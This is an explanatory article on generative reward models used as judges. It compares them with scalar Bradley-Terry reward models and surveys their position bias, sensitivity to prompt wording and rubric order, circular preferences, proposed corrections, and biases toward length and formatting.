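# Generative reward models as judges: why their preference judgements are fragile

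## How generative judges and scalar reward models reach a preference

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a request and one or more answers and writes out which answer is better. AI developers use these models in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. An older design, the scalar reward model, outputs one number for each answer, and the higher number marks the preferred answer. Papers also call it a discriminative reward model or a sequence classifier. The term "generative judge" covers any language model that gives its preference as text, whether it was trained to judge or only prompted to do so (a practice called LLM-as-a-judge).

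Both designs make mistakes, but generative judges make some that an ordinary scalar model cannot, because the two differ in what they take as input and how they turn it into a preference.

### What the judgements are for

Evaluators use preference judgements to compare systems. They give two chatbots the same questions, have a judge pick the better answer to each, and count the wins. A deployed system can also generate several answers to one request and return the highest-ranked one, which is called best-of-N selection.

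Training is the use with the most at stake. In the standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards. A generative judge can also supply the reward. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a judge compares each new answer with a reference answer and may return A, B or a tie. The new answer receives 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference and 0 if not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models also filter model-written examples used to train another model.

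A judge's systematic error does more damage in training than in ranking chatbots. If a judge overrates long answers, its comparison of two chatbots will be somewhat skewed, but a chatbot trained on its rewards will start writing long answers.

### One number per answer

A scalar reward model starts from a pretrained language model, called its backbone. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) with a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, the backbone is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the number comes from the token that ends the answer. The input is the request and one answer, without the competing answer.

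Human raters seldom supply such numbers. They say which of two answers they prefer, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength is written as e to the power of a score r, the rule becomes

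P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being the answer a rater would choose. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because the formula uses only the difference. Since both answers in a training pair respond to the same request, this training does not set a common level for scores across requests.

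The training loss for a pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over the data set. If the raters chose A in the example, the loss is 0.37. If they chose B, it is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores much harder in the other direction. A pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin contributes almost nothing. Developers have tried variants, such as a margin term for strong preferences, but the plain version has lasted, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still sets out the same probability and the same loss.

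Scoring each answer separately guarantees two properties of the ranking. It does not depend on the order of the answers, because the model computes r(A) without using B as input. It is also transitive. If r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C), so the ranking cannot form a cycle.

It is the separate reading that does the work here, and the numerical output alone would not be enough. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, also trained a scalar variant that takes both answers as input and outputs one number for the pair. Nothing in that design guarantees that swapping the answers reverses the result. (On their data the two variants were about equally accurate.)

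Transitivity also limits what scalar reward models can represent. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as majorities sometimes do, no set of single scores can reproduce their choices. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) see it as an advantage of generative judges that they model the preference between two answers directly, without assuming that each answer has its own score.

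A scalar reward model's preferences can be transitive and independent of answer order but still wrong. A program that scored every answer by its number of letters would have both properties, but no one should use it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested five scalar reward models on 350 difficult pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer. The models picked the correct answer in 59% to 64% of pairs. On the coding pairs, four of the five scored exactly 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

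A reward model can also rank two answers correctly but with little confidence. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat the Bradley-Terry probability as the model's confidence and test whether it drops when a request contains typing errors or an answer arrives in a different format. A drop from 0.69 to 0.52 would not change the ranking or the measured accuracy, but a slightly larger drop would reverse the ranking.

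### A verdict in words

The generative approach took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted to evaluate chatbots on open-ended questions that have no answer key, so they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six models and judged which was better. On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

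The 85% figure did a lot to make the practice respectable, but it leaves out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The figure therefore covers only comparisons on which GPT-4 was stable. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, so GPT-4 still did about as well as a person. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), later work moved on to harder test sets and to models built specifically for judging.

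The MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints, is an example of the input to a generative judge. The model must act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and write a short comparison before its verdict. It must also ignore the position of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, though later measurements of position bias show that this instruction does not suffice. The user's question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, follow the instructions. The judge's reply must end with A, B, or C for a tie.

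The model then generates one token at a time, each conditional on all the text so far. It first writes a rationale, which explains which answer is better and why, and then a verdict token, a single letter that gives its decision. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Assistant A replies "Dolphin and shark." Assistant B replies that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained judge writes that A's answer is thin and B's is more detailed, but that the user asked for two species and B named three, and it chooses A. An untrained judge, given the same pair, describes B's list as more comprehensive.

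The order of the answers can affect every step of this process. "A, then B" and "B, then A" are different inputs, and the network's design doesn't force it to prefer the same answer in both cases. The judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it generates the text for each comparison separately.

### Reading the result

The simplest way to get a preference from a generative judge is to read the letter it wrote to name the better response. Some replies contain no letter, or contain it in a form that the evaluator's program cannot find. Evaluators usually count these invalid outputs as wrong. A scalar model cannot fail this way because it always returns a number.

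The alternative is to use the probability the model gives each possible verdict token. If the judge puts 0.62 on "A", 0.30 on "B" and the rest on other tokens, dividing 0.62 by the 0.92 total for "A" and "B" gives a preference of 0.67 for A. The written verdict would be "A" whether this preference was 0.67 or 0.99, so using the probability keeps information about the margin that is lost in the written verdict. *GRAM* (2025) trains a judge of this kind by minimising the negative log probability of the correct label token, given the instructions, the request and both answers. To score a single new answer, GRAM pairs it with a reference answer and uses the probability that the new one wins.

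When the judge writes a rationale before its verdict, the token's probability is only the chance of that verdict given that particular rationale. If the rationale favours A, the probability of "A" will tend to be nearly 1. The judge's overall preference is an average over all the rationales it might have written. Mahan and colleagues approximate that average by sampling 32 judgements and taking a majority vote. If 22 of the 32 favour A, the estimated preference is 0.69, the same as in the scalar example above. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse gives log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, which is the difference between the two scores in that example. The judge's verdicts can therefore be used in a training method that expects scores.

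Probabilities also make it possible to remove the judge's dependence on answer order. Running the judge twice with the answers swapped, then averaging the two probabilities for A, gives the same result whichever answer came first. This doubles the computation and hides the disagreement between the two runs without explaining it. The averaged preferences can still be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

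### Prompted and trained judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions. A trained judge has also learned from pairs with known preferences, the same kind of data that a scalar model uses.

Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgements for each pair of answers and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label. They then trained the model to make the matching judgements more probable relative to the others. For pairs on which all eight samples might reach the same verdict, they told the model which answer to favour and had it write a rationale to fit. Other developers use reinforcement learning and reward correct verdicts. All these methods check the verdict against the human label but don't check whether the rationale is sound, so a judge can get full credit for a correct verdict that follows a bad argument.

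How much training improves a generative judge depends on the method. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf judge agreed with the preference label in 60.0% of pairs. Training it on its own rationales that had led to correct verdicts raised this to only 60.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. (The labels came from another generative judge, so the figures measure agreement with that judge and only indirectly with people.) Mahan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues likewise found that imitating correct judgements was not enough, and that the model improved when training also included incorrect ones. The choice of base model matters too. The HelpSteer3-Preference team failed to train a generative reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama they had used for their scalar models, but succeeded with a 49-billion-parameter model that reasons before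 it responds.

### Two answers, one answer or several

Most of the examples so far use pairwise judging, in which the model chooses between two answers. In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer and either scores it, perhaps from 1 to 10, or says "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues describe judges that first reason about a mathematical solution and then use the probability of the "Yes" token as the score. Like a scalar model, a pointwise generative judge is unaffected by the order of the answers because it sees only one at a time. But Zheng and colleagues pointed out that separate grades may fail to distinguish two answers of similar quality, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

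In best-of-N judging, the judge picks the best of several answers or ranks them. One prompt can hold all the answers, or a pairwise judge can compare them two at a time. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if each pair runs in both orders, while pointwise judging needs only ten scores. A knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons, but if the judge's preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on which answers meet first. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer sits out the first match wins.

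An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which differs greatly between formats. Random guessing picks the better of two answers 50% of the time and the best of four 25% of the time. It puts three answers in the right order 16.7% of the time and four answers 4.2% of the time. A judge that ranks four answers perfectly 18% of the time therefore does so about four times as often as random guessing would.

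### Qualities that need the document

A judge can assess response-level attributes, such as tone, fluency and harmlessness, from the request and the answer alone. To assess context-level attributes, it must also check the material supplied with the request, such as a contract, a search result or a long conversation. The most important context-level attribute is faithfulness, which is whether the supplied context supports everything the answer states.

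Suppose a user supplies a museum's information page, which says the museum opens from Tuesday to Sunday, and asks about visiting on Monday morning. One answer reads, "Yes, Monday morning is a lovely time to visit! Doors open at ten, and the galleries are usually quiet before lunch." Another reads, "No, it's closed Mondays." The first answer is warmer, fuller and more fluent, but it is wrong. Its wording doesn't reveal the error, so a judge has to compare the answer with the opening days on the page and then give the error more weight than all the answer's other qualities.

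Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *LongRM*. They argue that existing reward models focus on response-level attributes such as helpfulness and safety and neglect consistency with the context. The MT-Bench prompt fits that description. Of the six qualities it lists, only accuracy and perhaps relevance would lead a judge to check a supplied document, and the prompt has no slot for one.

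Scalar models can also misjudge the answers. A scalar model can take the document as part of its input, and it will give the friendly answer the same score in either position, but if that score depends on warmth and fluency, it will be consistently wrong.

### Accuracy in one order and in both

A pairwise verdict can depend on the order of the answers, so a careful evaluator runs each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose an evaluator does this for 100 pairs, and the judge picks the better answer in both orders on 55 pairs, in only one order on 30, and in neither on 15.

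The judge's average accuracy, the share of all 200 verdicts that are correct, is (2 × 55 + 30) / 200, or 70%. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly both times, is 55%. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changed with the swap, is 30%. Without ties or invalid outputs, average accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Average accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
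|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 55 | 30 | 15 | 70% | 55% | 30% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin each time (expected) | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Scalar model, right on 70 pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0% |

The judge that always picks the first answer writes the same letter in both orders, but that letter refers to a different answer each time, so its flip rate is 100%. Its average accuracy is the same as random guessing would give. The judge in the example has the same average accuracy as a scalar model that is right on 70 pairs, although the scalar model never contradicts itself. A low flip rate doesn't prove quality either, because the scalar model is wrong on 30 pairs in both orders, twice as many as the judge in the example. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) argues more broadly that judges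 with similar overall accuracy can fail for quite different reasons, and it reports accuracy separately for eight conditions, including position.

Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie unless the judge picked the same winner in both orders. If ties are left out, the judge in the example decided 70 pairs and got 55 of them right, or 79%. The same verdicts can therefore be scored as 55%, 70% or 79%, depending on how they are counted.

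Tan and colleagues ran every JudgeBench pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so their figures for generative judges are consistent accuracies. Under this rule, a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and kept its guess would score 50%. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 51%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. Ties aside, that score is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 51% to 75%, so GPT-4o may have been much better than chance but inconsistent between orders. They also place nearly all the older trained judges below the random baseline, but only PandaLM, at 13%, fell clearly below 25%, and a strong preference for one position would be enough to explain its score. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that they added later, reached 81% at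 its highest setting, well above both chance levels.

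## Changing the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt

A judge can change its verdict when an evaluator swaps the order of the two answers, rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, or asks the same question again, although none of these should affect the verdict. How often this happens depends mostly on the judge. On one hard test set, swapping the answers reverses about 2% of verdicts from the best reasoning models and about 40% from small models.

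### Swapping the two answers

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of two news summaries affects which one a judge prefers. Three judges compared pairs of summaries of the same article and picked the better one or called a tie. The summaries came from SummEval, a collection that experts and crowdworkers had rated. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, was 0, so the judgements varied little by chance.

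The table covers only the pairs on which the order changed the verdict. The percentages are shares of those pairs.

| Judge | Order-affected pairs | Picked the first summary both times | Picked the second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 (27%) | 68 (48%) | 36 (25%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 (8%) | 273 (83%) | 29 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 (0.1%) | 794 (87%) | 113 (12%) |

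GPT-4o-mini and Haiku differ more than the 83% and 87% suggest. Zhang and colleagues don't give the total number of pairs for these counts, but their main experiment used 1,000. If the total is the same here, Haiku picked whichever summary came second on 79% of all pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek on 7%.

Haiku picked the summary shown second in both orders 794 times, and the one shown first only once. A judge that was merely unsure would have done each about equally often, so the direction of the changes matters as much as their number.

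To separate quality from position, Zhang and colleagues give each pair a quality gap θ, which is positive if A is better, and each judge a position effect β, which is positive if the judge leans towards the first answer. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

Adding the equations for the two orders cancels the position effect β and leaves the quality gap θ, while subtracting them leaves β. An evaluator who runs only one order measures the sum of θ and β, and can't tell whether the judge preferred an answer for its quality or its position.

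The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Haiku. Leaving ties aside, these values mean the judges pick the second of two equally good summaries 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek's bias is small enough that it may be zero. Haiku's may be even larger than the estimate, because the method tends to underestimate bias. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a β of 2.0, they recovered only 1.40.

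Newer models do better, though not all of them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on 350 JudgeBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Most of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text. The others were generative judges that wrote only a verdict and a probability, some of them after reasoning.

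| Judge | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 2.6% |
| Five strongest single-pass decision models | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning | 29.3% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning, a small generative judge | 43.1% |

Size only partly explains how often a model flips, and training evidently matters too. The 9-billion-parameter version of Kev flipped about as often as the 4-billion one, while pplx-flash, a 4.5-billion-parameter decision model from the same base family, flipped on 23.1% of pairs.

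The strongest reasoning judges have almost no position bias, at least on this test, but they are also slower and more expensive. A training run may need thousands of judgements per batch, which pushes developers towards cheaper judges that still change their preference when the answers are reordered.

### When the order decides

Under the formula, swapping the two answers changes which one the judge is more likely to pick whenever the position effect is larger than the quality gap. For example, GPT-4o-mini has a β of −0.57. If answer A is slightly better, with θ = 0.3, the judge picks it 37% of the time when it comes first and 85% of the time when it comes second. If A is much better, with θ = 1.5, the figures are 87% and 98%, so A is the more likely pick in either order.

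*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Shi and colleagues, which found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and not on the difference in their length. In Subramanian's tests, Kev-4B flipped on 38.6% of JudgeBench pairs but on 15.5% to 19.8% of pairs from three test sets that it judged more accurately.

How much order affects a verdict depends on how large a difference the judge can detect between the two answers. In each JudgeBench pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, but two solutions can look similar to a judge that can't check the mathematics, and their order can then decide the verdict. This is a problem when the verdicts are used for training, because they depend most on order for the pairs the judge is least able to evaluate.

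### The order of the score options

Pointwise judging avoids the problem of answer order, but its prompt usually contains a rubric listing what each score means, and that list also has an order.

Xu and colleagues had six open-weight judges score chatbot answers, stories and summaries from 1 to 5. Each judge scored each item ten times, with the score descriptions in a different order each time, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time, regardless of the items' quality.

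On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the worst case, moving a criterion up or down the list shifted its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

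These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the rubric in its usual order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test set. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall lean, it differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes are probably due to tie-breaking. A judge run at temperature 0 with a single rubric order gives mostly whole-number scores, so several answers may share the top score until averaging separates them. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for a system that has to return one answer, because its choice can depend on the order of the rubric.

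### Asking again

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, because small rounding differences can vary between runs. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) ran identical prompts five times on 100 examples per model at a temperature just above 0. The judgements matched 89.8% of the time. Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.89, but it fell to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

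Subramanian repeated 50 JudgeBench requests with the five strongest decision models. Four gave the same verdict every time, and the fifth, d1-ultra, did so 96% of the time. All five change their verdict on roughly 8% to 13% of pairs when the answers swap places, so most of those changes must come from the order rather than chance.

At higher sampling temperatures, a judge's preference can flip between runs even if the order of the answers has no effect. For example, if a judge picks A with a probability of 0.9 in either order, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Evaluators who sample at such temperatures should therefore repeat the same order a few times before attributing a flip to position.

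### Rewording the instructions

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompt affects the scores. They took existing judge prompts for tasks such as checking an answer's correctness or rating a summary, and had Claude 3 Opus reword each one four times. Five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi-K2.5, then scored the same material with the original prompt and all four rewordings. The judges scored answers one at a time, so the results can't be converted into flip rates.

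When the prompt changed, agreement fell far below the κ of 0.89 for an unchanged prompt. Subasic and colleagues give an overall κ of 0.24, while the average in their breakdown by task and model is 0.40. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when judges checked whether evidence supported an answer. It was 0.47 for correctness, 0.28 for open-ended answers rated on a ten-point scale, and 0.26 for a yes-or-no question about the quality of a dialogue reply.

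There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Fleiss' κ counts a 7 against an 8 as a complete disagreement, which is harsh on a ten-point scale. Annotators also rated the equivalence of the rewordings at only 76 out of 100 on average. For example, one rewording changed the criterion for a response from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher bar. Still, ten human annotators using the same rewordings reached a κ of 0.80, so loose paraphrasing can't fully explain the results.

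How much the prompt's wording matters depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. On three data sets with human ratings, the best of the five prompts improved the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original, which suggests that many of the changes to individual scores cancel out in aggregate. Close rankings are more sensitive to wording. When a judge scored four models on a reading-comprehension test, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third depending on the prompt, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to fourth. On one dialogue task, however, all five prompts produced the same ranking.

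Most of the judges in this experiment are now old. Subasic and colleagues included GPT-5.1 in a small comparison, but they measured how far it agreed with GPT-4o, not whether it is steadier than older models when the wording changes.

### Preferences that form a circle

Inconsistency can also appear across pairs. Suppose a judge compares three answers, with each pair in one order only:

- With A first and B second, it gives A a 70% chance.
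- With B first and C second, it gives B a 70% chance.
- With C first and A second, it gives C a 60% chance.

Suppose a judge compares three answers in pairs and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts don't identify a best answer, because each answer loses once. If the winner was shown first in every comparison, a bias towards the first answer could have produced all three verdicts.

The log-odds of the three verdicts are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, which add up to 2.10. If each answer had a fixed score and position had no effect, the log-odds would be score differences, and they would add up to 0 around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. A bias of 0.70 towards the first answer in each comparison accounts for the entire sum. With that bias removed, the judge favours A over B at 54%, B over C at 54%, and A over C at 57%, which gives a consistent ranking of A, B, C.

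Circular preferences can also reflect real differences between the answers. Suppose that, from best to worst, three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on completeness, and C, A, B on conciseness. A judge that picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, regardless of the order in which it sees each pair.

If the answers are swapped in each comparison, a cycle in the judge's real preferences stays the same, while one caused by position bias reverses to B over A, C over B, and A over C. Averaging the results from both orders therefore removes the cycles caused by position bias and keeps the real ones.

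### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the options, but this does very little. When Xu and colleagues tried it with score options, the position effect stayed at 99% of its original size. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. The more effective remedies change the procedure or the judge.

An evaluator who judges each pair in both orders must decide what to do when the verdicts disagree. The cautious choice is to call the pair a tie, but how many decisions this removes depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 with reasoning would turn 5 of its 350 JudgeBench pairs into ties. Haiku 4.5, if its 908 order-affected summary pairs came from 1,000, would have at most 92 decisions left. Those 92 would also tend to be the easy ones, so the judge's accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on the full set. In training,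 a tie supplies no preference between the two answers, and most ties occur on pairs that the judge rates as close.

Averaging the two probabilities keeps a verdict for every pair. It raised Kev-4B's accuracy by 5.5 points on JudgeBench and by about 2 points on three other sets. For four stronger decision models on three further test sets, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +1.4 points. These gains are modest for twice the computation, but the need for a fair comparison between two chatbots may justify it.

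Averaging the two orders also shrinks the margins. Suppose A is better by 1 in log-odds, a 73% preference, and the judge favours the first answer by 3. It gives A 98% when A comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so A still wins, but the two answers look nearly tied.

For rubrics, averaging over a few orders is enough. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Asking ten times with the same order gave 8%. The improvement was mainly in judges with a strong bias.

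Varying the wording is harder to recommend in general. When Subramanian gave Kev-4B three versions of the instructions in both orders, for six calls in all, accuracy did not consistently improve over the two-call average. Subasic and colleagues got closer agreement with human ratings by keeping only scores that more than half of their five prompts produced. But there was a majority in only 59% of cases, and dropping the other cases makes any judge look better. They also trained a small classifier to predict when one prompt is enough, which cut the average from five calls to about two. Its choices matched the full five-prompt procedure 86% of the time.

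**Statistical correction.** *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates each judge's position bias from all its comparisons together and subtracts it. The method applies the calculation from the circle above on a larger scale, with a score for each competitor and one order effect for each judge. It doesn't strictly need both orders of any pair, because a circle of single-order comparisons can reveal the bias. However, single scores can't represent a real circle of preferences, and if the evaluator has run only one order, the method will mistake such a circle for position bias.

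Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges and used them to rank between 5 and 20 chatbots on three benchmarks. In one stress test, they kept the answers in the same order in 95% of the comparisons and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL predicted them about as well as before.

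This makes DIAL a good fit for leaderboards. It is less obviously useful for a single verdict in a training run, because it assumes that a judge is equally biased on every pair, and the bias on any one pair may differ from the average.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to train the judge itself to be more consistent. The model writes eight judgements of each pair of answers. The method combines their average verdict with the labels from earlier rounds of training to label the pair, then rewards the model for verdicts that match that label. It adds a small reward for rationales that resemble the others.

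The consistent accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench and from 69.7% to 74.2% on RewardBench, a general test set for reward models. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached only 51.1% and 71.4%. Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.7 points, so most of the 4.5-point gain in consistent accuracy seems to come from fewer flips. If the ordinary figures are close to the average over both orders, the flip rate fell from about 18% to about 12%.

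The extra computation is all in training, and the finished judge needs only one call per pair. Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used such labels to filter out pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts. A more serious worry is that the reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped. A judge that always picked the second answer would give the same verdict on every attempt and receive the full reward for its verdicts. The method seems to rely on the starting model's errors being scattered enough for the majority to be right.

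### Consistent and still wrong

None of these remedies supplies knowledge the judge lacks or specifies whose preferences it should follow. For this reason, Cai and colleagues treat agreement with people as a separate problem and add a second step that adjusts the corrected scores to fit a limited number of human comparisons.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues predicted how a given person would judge a pair of summaries, first from other people's verdicts alone and then with GPT-4o-mini's order-corrected verdicts added. Adding the model's verdicts raised accuracy for experts from 43.7% to 65.3% but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Even after correction for position bias, the judge's preferences were much closer to the experts' than to the crowdworkers'.

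When a question has a correct answer, a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. GPT-5.6 with reasoning got 6.9% of the JudgeBench pairs wrong, or about 24 of the 350, but changed its verdict on only 5 when the answers were swapped. At least 19 of its errors were therefore the same in both orders, so swapping the answers would not have revealed them.

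## Preferring an answer for its length, style or language

A judge that favours long answers will do so whichever answer comes first, so swapping their order can't reveal this kind of preference. Researchers instead rewrite an answer to change its length, style or language, and check whether the verdict changes. Scalar reward models have no position bias, but they also fail these tests.

### Adding a misleading feature

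The broadest of these tests is JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026). It separates bias from ordinary error. A judge makes an ordinary error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic, but it shows bias if it accepts 7 only when the answer sounds confident.

Suppose a user asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer is "0.9 > 0.11" and the other is "0.11 > 0.9", and the judge picks the correct one. Now the wrong answer becomes "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", or it gets the heading "Analysis Summary" and a conclusion in bold. Neither change adds a reason to believe it. If the judge now prefers it, the extra length or formatting has changed the verdict.

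The benchmark takes the pairs a judge first got right and reports the share it gets wrong after the change. If a judge is right on 200 of 300 original pairs and then gets 50 of those 200 wrong, its rate is 25%. The 100 pairs it got wrong from the start don't count, so the rate doesn't penalise a judge for lacking knowledge. The rate does include some ordinary instability, because a judge with only a slight preference may switch answers after any rewording.

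JudgeBiasBench covers twelve biases. Seven concern the writing: length, attractive formatting, citations, an assertive tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, and specific-looking details such as numbers. To test these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in pairs that people had already judged, adding the feature to the worse answer and weakening it in the better one. The benchmark tests two identity biases by putting a prefix such as "I am a woman" on the better answer. It tests another two biases by leaving the answers unchanged and adding a misleading cue around them, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse one. The last is position bias.

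Rewriting an answer can change its quality along with its style. Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten or prefixed pair again, and kept a pair only if Gemini's preference matched the original human label. They kept 291 of the 500 length pairs. This filter also discards pairs where the added length led Gemini to prefer the wrong answer, so the benchmark probably understates how often strong judges fail.

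### Biases that both kinds of judge share

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested eleven generative judges and seven scalar reward models. For nine of the judges, the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column is an unweighted average over the nine biases that can affect both kinds of model.

| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Citations | Assertive tone | Race prefix | Average of nine |
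|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 29.5 | 21.7 |
| Selene-1-Mini | Trained to judge | 23.9 | 47.9 | 21.6 | 43.8 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
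| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Trained to judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 30.1 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 30.8 | 40.4 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 55.0 | 26.2 |

Generative judges and scalar models are both biased towards longer and better-formatted answers. Length misled each of the eighteen judges at least 11% of the time, and formatting at least 12%. On average, formatting misled the two kinds about equally often, at 34% for generative judges and 36% for scalar models. Length misled generative judges more often than scalar models (39% against 25%), and so did citations (22% against 8%). These averages include some weak old judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

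How a model was trained seems to matter more than whether it outputs text or a number. Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge, switched to the longer wrong answer in 41% of cases. The Skywork scalar model, built on Qwen3-8B and trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preferences, did so in 12.5%. The training didn't help with formatting, where both models switched in 22% of cases. The generative models trained specifically as judges did badly, but they are also small and mostly built on old base models, so comparing them with Claude or Kimi isn't a fair test of that training.

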